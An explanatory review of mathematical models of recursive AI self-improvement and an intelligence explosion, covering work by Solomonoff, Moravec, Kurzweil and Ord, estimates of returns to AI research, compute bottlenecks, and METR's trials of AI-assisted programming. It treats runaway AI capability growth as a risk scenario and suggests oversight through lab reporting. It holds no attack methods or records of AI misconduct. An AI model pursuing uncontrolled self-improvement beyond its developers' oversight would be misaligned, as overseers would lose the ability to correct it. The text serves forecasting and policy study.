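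Buying twice as many chips once, or moving half of the AI researchers to safety work, changes k but not p, so it shifts the date of the infinity without removing it. With λ = 0.6, halving the workforce makes the time until the infinity 52% longer. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting effort removes the infinity only if the diverted share keeps rising with capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, gives central estimates that put r at about 1.39. Li and colleagues use these estimates as an example, in which developers would have to divert 47% of the AI workforce once capability is ten times today's and 85% once it is a thousand times today's.

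Replacing L by CA is a large simplification. It describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a labour explosion rather than an explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use AI to make AI more intelligent whenever that helped more. But the equation also leaves out other constraints on research. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power for experiments, limited training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. Any of these could make growth slower than the equation implies.

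Cunningham and colleagues handle such limits by splitting p into two parts, each measured as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. The first part is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries, with an elasticity of 1 − β. The second is the indirect effect, in which efficiency raises AI capability and capability raises discoveries. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two steps. Progress accelerates on its own if the two parts add up to more than 1.

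With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 if capability rises in proportion to efficiency. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI only 0.5% more capable at research, the total falls to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the explosion becomes a fizzle, even though ideas are no harder to find and researchers duplicate no more work. A shortage of one input could lower an elasticity like this even after an acceleration had begun.

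### Solomonoff and Moravec

AI researchers modeled this loop mathematically before economists did. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. As computing got cheaper, the same budget would buy still more artificial scientists.

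He wrote c for the size of the scientific community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Writing x for the computing power a dollar buys and R for the rate of spending, his two assumptions are:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = (ln 2/4)c

Together they give dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1). Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the community grows as it would with p = 2. Any positive rate of spending therefore makes c infinite in finite time, and the budget affects only when this happens. Solomonoff calculates that it takes 4.6 years if each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing drives most of the growth.

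Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he called the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years. In an afterthought, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far better than people can by talking. In Jones's notation this means a λ above 1, whereas λ is usually assumed to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

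Ord reduces the model to the series that Chalmers also used, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they run a million times as fast, and the remaining generations, which are infinitely many, must all fit into two minutes. Designers who think a million times faster might design a new chip in that time, but no factory could make it that quickly.

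*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) makes the model more realistic in two ways. Each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and people add knowledge as well as computers. If only people contribute, they add knowledge at a steady rate, and computer speed follows Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, growth looks like Moore's law for a long time and then runs away.

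In this model, there is little sign of the singularity until shortly before it happens. Suppose computing had been doubling every two years. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, computing is improving only 10% faster than it used to, yet it will reach infinity in about seven years. When computers contribute as much as people, the remaining time is exactly one of the old doubling times, or two years.

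Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that every piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, since new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes longer to search. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If the world's computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential. If it grows as the square of knowledge, because computers become both better and more numerous, progress again becomes infinite in a finite time. He was surprised that such a weak assumption was enough to produce this result.

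The threshold is lower still in Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where any value of p above 1 makes A reach infinity. If p = 1 + 1/n, this happens at year n, so a p of 1.2 gives year 5 and a p of 1.01 gives year 100. But crossing the threshold by a small margin changes the first few years very little. With p = 1.01, A is about 169 after five years, compared with 148 for a pure exponential.

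### Kurzweil's A log A

Kurzweil discussed these equations with Vinge and Moravec in 2003. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA log A, which grows slightly faster than kA but more slowly than kA<sup>p</sup> for any p above 1. A then grows double-exponentially, meaning that its number of digits doubles at regular intervals, but it remains finite at every date.

The reason is how quickly the doubling times shrink. When A grows at a rate of kA log A, successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of these times is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. When the rate is kA(log A)², the doubling times are proportional to 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on. Their sum is finite, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

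Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, does not predict a mathematical singularity. He doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* contains a derivation of hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil dismisses for much the same reason.

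His doubt is a good reason to reject an actual infinity, but it gives little support to A log A. Moravec's version, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), starts at the same rate as the three curves in the table and reaches about 600 after two years, 190 million after three and 10<sup>64</sup> after five. It stays ahead of the p = 1.2 curve until the last thousandth of a second before that curve becomes infinite. If A measures anything that takes up matter or energy, a finite world has no room for 10<sup>64</sup> times today's amount either, so both equations must fail at some point, though Kurzweil's fails sooner.

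Ord gives a better argument for A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. But Ord adds that even a little duplicated work or depletion of ideas could undo this result, so on this argument alone he would treat double-exponential growth as a curiosity.

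### Ord's theorem

Ord's main argument concerns generation time, the length of one round of improvement. AI improves in separate rounds rather than continuously. A company uses its current AI to help design a new system, then must train, test and deploy that system before it can help design the next one.

In the continuous equation, with p = 2 and A = 1 at the start, A becomes infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds that each add A² to A, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. On any given date, only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite, however fast the improvements grow. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a week or a second.

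Ord's theorem sets out when an infinity is possible. A reaches infinity at a finite date if it meets both of these conditions, and only then:

- *The Zeno condition.* The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The name refers to the Greek philosopher Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- *The boundlessness condition.* The improvements add up to more than any finite amount, so that A eventually passes every level.

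In one case that passes, the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and each adds 1 to A. A then exceeds every finite level within a year, even though the improvements never get larger.

The Zeno condition fails if the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because these times have no finite total. A is then finite on every date, even if each round multiplies it by 2<sup>A</sup>. Starting at 1, A would become 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it would be a number with 620 digits.

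Meeting one condition, however strongly, does not make up for failing the other. The steepness of a curve is the size of an improvement divided by the time it takes. No single round can deliver an infinite improvement, so the time per round must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Solomonoff's series meets both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the last.

The theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic an explosion would feel. In another of Ord's passing cases, round n takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> of a year and adds 1/n to A. The first million rounds take more than 13 years and raise A by only about 14, and A becomes infinite only after about a century. The failing case with its 620 digits would be more dangerous. Ord adds that making research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same dangers.

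Two other models support the result about delay. Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement adds to AI labour only after a fixed deployment time, A stays finite on every date, however high r is. With r at about 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still double-exponential growth. The proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly.

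Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. Under Jones's equation, the ratio is r. When research is fast enough, the length of the cycle limits growth. For example, if the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, and extra chips or researchers cannot speed this up unless they shorten the cycle.

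Burtsev also shows that a single laboratory may be too small a system to study. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 of a unit in its own next cycle, so that alone its gains would fizzle out. If each unit also adds 0.4 of a unit to the other laboratory's next cycle, the ratio for the pair is 1.1, and their combined gains grow.

### How an explosion might unfold

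Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects these rewrites to stop producing improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

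Training is probably the most important slow step. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Developers could get around this delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Nobody yet knows how far either approach can go.

If generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects four phases, which he numbers from zero:

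0. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more and more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. For this period, growth is faster than exponential.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length. A grows exponentially again, but at a machine's pace.
3. A approaches a ceiling and levels off, and the whole curve turns out to be an S-curve.

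A minimum round length keeps A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but A can still grow very fast. Suppose that A doubles in every round, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years, and A would become infinite at the end of the tenth year. If no round can take less than three months, the rounds reach that length after a little under eight years, when A has grown about 16,000-fold. A then doubles every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. By the end of the tenth year, A has grown about eight million-fold in total.

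A hyperbola fitted during phase 1 would match the data well and give a definite date, but the forecast would be wrong as soon as phase 2 began. Phase 2 itself is less certain than Ord's outline suggests, because it requires every round to deliver the same proportional gain. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, growth slows as soon as the rounds stop getting shorter. In Burtsev's model, progress within one approach to AI similarly speeds up for a while and then fades as that approach nears its limit. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start the process again.

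### Ceilings

A ceiling could stop the growth at several different heights, and Ord distinguishes these:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- *Resources.* The best possible algorithms on the best possible hardware would still have only one star's worth of energy until they spread beyond the solar system, which would be slow.
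- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program that uses the same computing power.
- *Training data.* Some knowledge is missing from the available data, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words.
- *The starting point.* Progress may stall even earlier because of limitations in the AI that began the process.

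Ord argues that an explosion might stop well below the highest of these ceilings, and that different explosions might stop at different levels. Writers on the subject often assume instead that an explosion would reach the highest one, and then reason about a being that knows everything or never makes a mistake. A hyperbolic model could still be useful if the explosion stopped early. If the ceiling were a million times higher than the starting point, the model might predict most of the rise and be wrong only about the end.

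Missing data and a poor starting point are the most serious of these limits for Good's conclusion, because they could leave an AI superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others.

### The choice of measure

All these models treat A as a number, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intelligence. Ord warns that the shape of the curve depends on the choice of measure, as it does with Elo ratings in chess. Researchers can always replace a measure with its logarithm, which turns exponential growth into linear growth and double-exponential growth into exponential growth. The finding that AI is improving "faster than exponentially" may therefore depend on the scale.

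A mathematical singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure. If A grows beyond every limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too, by the same date. Ord therefore considers the test for infinity more robust than the test for faster-than-exponential growth.

The measures stop agreeing when one of them has a maximum. Suppose engineers track how many tasks an AI completes, on average, between failures. If it fails on one task in a hundred, the figure is about 100. If its failure rate falls to zero on some date, the figure goes to infinity on that date, but the success rate only rises from 99% to 100%, which is possible. Ord compares this with the event horizon of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 contained an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates. He is similarly cautious about METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on how long a task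 AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI perfectly completes tasks of the kind tested, whatever their length.

In the economic models, A usually means efficiency, which may have the same weakness. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the results. A could then reach infinity in the equation while AI still fell short of human ability in some fields.

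### Recognising an explosion from the data

A reader of the economic models could mistake accelerating growth for hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never infinite. A finite stretch of data can't show whether a curve will reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course.

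Even telling acceleration from steady growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues studied this with a model in which improvements arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises. They set r at about 1.39, with capability at first doubling about every 4.5 months, and included no delay. Without the randomness, A would become infinite after 16.7 months. The randomness turns that date into a range, whose width depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones.

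They then imagined an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows exactly what steady and accelerating progress would look like, and accepts a 5% risk of error.

| Effect of each improvement | 90% range for the date of infinity | Average time before the observer can tell | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rises by 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| A rises by 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
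| A doubles | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| A rises tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody knows which row comes closest to AI research. Real observers see model releases, papers and test scores rather than a clean record of every improvement. But they can also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how laboratories do their work. For example, Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

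## Measured returns to AI research

In most models of self-improving AI, progress speeds up if the return to research, r, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Economists have tried to measure r from the history of software and AI. Most of their central estimates for AI lie between 1 and 2, but most of the error ranges also include values below 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms have been improving, or whether they would keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing.

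### How to estimate r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. To take invented figures, suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every year. In three years efficiency doubles four times and effort three times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.33. If efficiency doubled only every 18 months, it would double twice in that time, and r would be about 0.67.

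This shortcut works only if both quantities have been growing at steady exponential rates. Even then, it gives only the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation, not the separate exponents. Such data can therefore show whether progress would accelerate but not how sharply, which also depends on β.

### Returns in other fields

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones. US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a simple ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate is 0.32, so research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. They measured effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least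 four years of college, as a stand-in for researchers' wages.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got a similar figure, 0.25, from the same data. But they could not statistically rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that the 66 years of data were only as useful as about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Anyone who uses the 0.32 figure therefore has to assume, on other grounds, that more research raised productivity.

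Ideas can also get harder to find while r stays high. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, a figure Thorstad cites that also comes from Bloom and colleagues. Effort therefore doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5. The low return for the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to the return on any single technology.

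### Estimates for software and AI

The best software data Erdil and colleagues had was for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing power newer versions needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated r for 2013 to 2024 at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so they could not rule out a value of 1. The simple ratio of growth rates would have been 2.4, but growth was too uneven for that method, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

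For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, roughly 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds an estimate and compares it with several from 2025. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* divides the pace of efficiency gains by the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* uses computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* covers vision and language models.

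| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
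| Eth and Davidson | Software, by field | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Not all rows of the table are independent of each other. For example, Tadepalli and Erdil et al. both rely on the finding that the computing power needed to classify images halves about every nine months.

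Chan and colleagues point out that most of these estimates measure training efficiency, the computing power needed to create a model. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, the computing power needed to use a finished model, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both. The data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger computers.

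Tadepalli addresses the first problem by giving half the weight to inference. In this estimate, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold, and the staff of leading laboratories grows by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.07. The result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. If computing power used for experiments is included, effort grows by about 1.15 a year in logarithmic terms and r falls to 0.8. If effort means research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by 23% a year, r rises to about 4.4.

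Tadepalli also argues that an r above 1 is not enough. Running more copies of an AI does not help with tasks it cannot do, so the tasks left to people would slow research unless AI also took over new ones quickly. To estimate the speed of that takeover, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, a figure fitted to just 15 tasks longer than four hours. The resulting return on capability, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

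Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion. The share depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too focused on past AI development to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and any explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than the best people. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two links in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

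### How fast algorithms improve

Existing estimates of that rate differ widely. The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year across models from 2012 to 2023. It considers only pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. *The Price of Progress* reached a similar figure from the prices of open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

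Developers now improve models a great deal after pre-training, so some researchers have tried to measure gains across the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), and tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also estimates about tenfold by comparing models that reached similar scores with different amounts of computing power. But its individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as "quite unreliable".

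Other estimates are more extreme in both directions. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stayed fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. This rate measures how quickly developers cut the computing power needed to match a level that AI had already reached, and matching an old level may be easier than reaching a new one.

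The next table shows how much these differences matter. It assumes that research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 3.7 |

### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same share of computing power in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together the innovations reduced the computing power needed about eightfold, less than the 22-fold reduction predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

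Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extended these trends to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

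If this is right, most of the measured progress in algorithms happened because companies kept buying more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, only the last part of the gain would have been available. Tadepalli puts that part at about 0.09 a year in logarithmic terms, which would make r about 0.1.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger modern models whose efficiency improves by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but does not improve compared with an ordinary Transformer.

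The figure may not stay this low. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the results for 2023 are long extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in its historical data and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

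### Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips

Chips also limit research because researchers need them to test ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually caps progress, however many researchers there are.

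In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

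They then changed one assumption. A realistic test of a new idea takes more computing power as models grow, so they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as research advances that even a fixed human workforce could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

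Whitfill and Wu could not tell which version is right, and the data are weak for both. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method reduced the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

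Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments, making experiments cheaper, or working on methods that need less computing power. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can mislead. A researcher who tested the Transformer only on tiny models would have badly underestimated it.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

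Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these measurements to get their threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They start with an r of 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They then estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. To keep the loop going, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

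They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026, at the end. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also speed up only part of research, because the rest depends on chips.

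Both numbers could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. That gain is an average. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have increased speed by 19%.

Other errors would have the opposite effect. The authors leave out growth in the computing power used to run AI on research because they do not know its share of spending. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Including such growth would increase the figure for research effort, lower r and raise the threshold. Converting efficiency to index points also assumes that better algorithms help a model as much as extra computing power does, which Gundlach and colleagues'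 findings call into question.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while making much slower progress in work where success is harder to measure.

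In their model, broad capabilities also accelerate only if gains in efficiency keep improving them enough. This link could weaken if, for example, a field lacked good training data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, probably in software, mathematics, games and other areas where a computer can check the result. They add that it could spread, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every kind of work.

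AI may also be able to improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall once the other algorithms accounted for most of the cost of training, until AI learned to improve those too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

### The data that laboratories could publish

Much of the information needed to settle these questions exists only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

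- the computing power used to train models released since 2024, from which outsiders could calculate gains in efficiency;
- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI on research tasks;
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately;
- total research spending each year, with a price index to adjust it;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

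They found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. Figures for total spending are of limited help because they do not show how much went to research. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports only that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing costs are growing fourfold a year.

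The best way to measure the chip bottleneck would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This experiment would be expensive, though replacing human labour with AI labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

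## Experiments and field studies of AI doing research and programming

Estimates of r rely on totals for whole companies and fields. Researchers have also measured AI's contribution directly, by timing people working with and without it and by having AI systems try to improve other systems or themselves. Recent AI clearly speeds up programming and some research tasks. But in the best-known experiments on self-improvement, the gains did not grow from one round to the next, and much of the extra code that programmers now write has not led to more products.

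### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its best-known trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

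The programmers listed their tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared how long these preset tasks took. Many earlier studies had instead counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can inflate without getting more work done.

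Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. The programmers predicted fairly accurately how long tasks would take relative to one another, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than their work in general.

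Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Someone starting a new program has no such advantage over the AI, so the slowdown may not apply to most programming. It is also weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better.

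The finding about self-reports is harder to dismiss, because estimates of self-improvement depend on such reports. Cunningham and colleagues estimated their 9% gain in research productivity per index point from engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up. Nobody knows whether these engineers share the bias of the programmers in the trial, but if they overestimated AI's help by the same ratio, the true speed-up would be about 2.7-fold and the gain about 6%, further below the 15% threshold.

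### Later measurements with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved the returning programmers 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% saved to 9% lost. The estimated saving for the newcomers was 4%, with an interval from 15% saved to 9% lost, so both intervals include zero.

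METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse.

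In the spring of 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, distinguishing the speed of their work from its value (METR 2026). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

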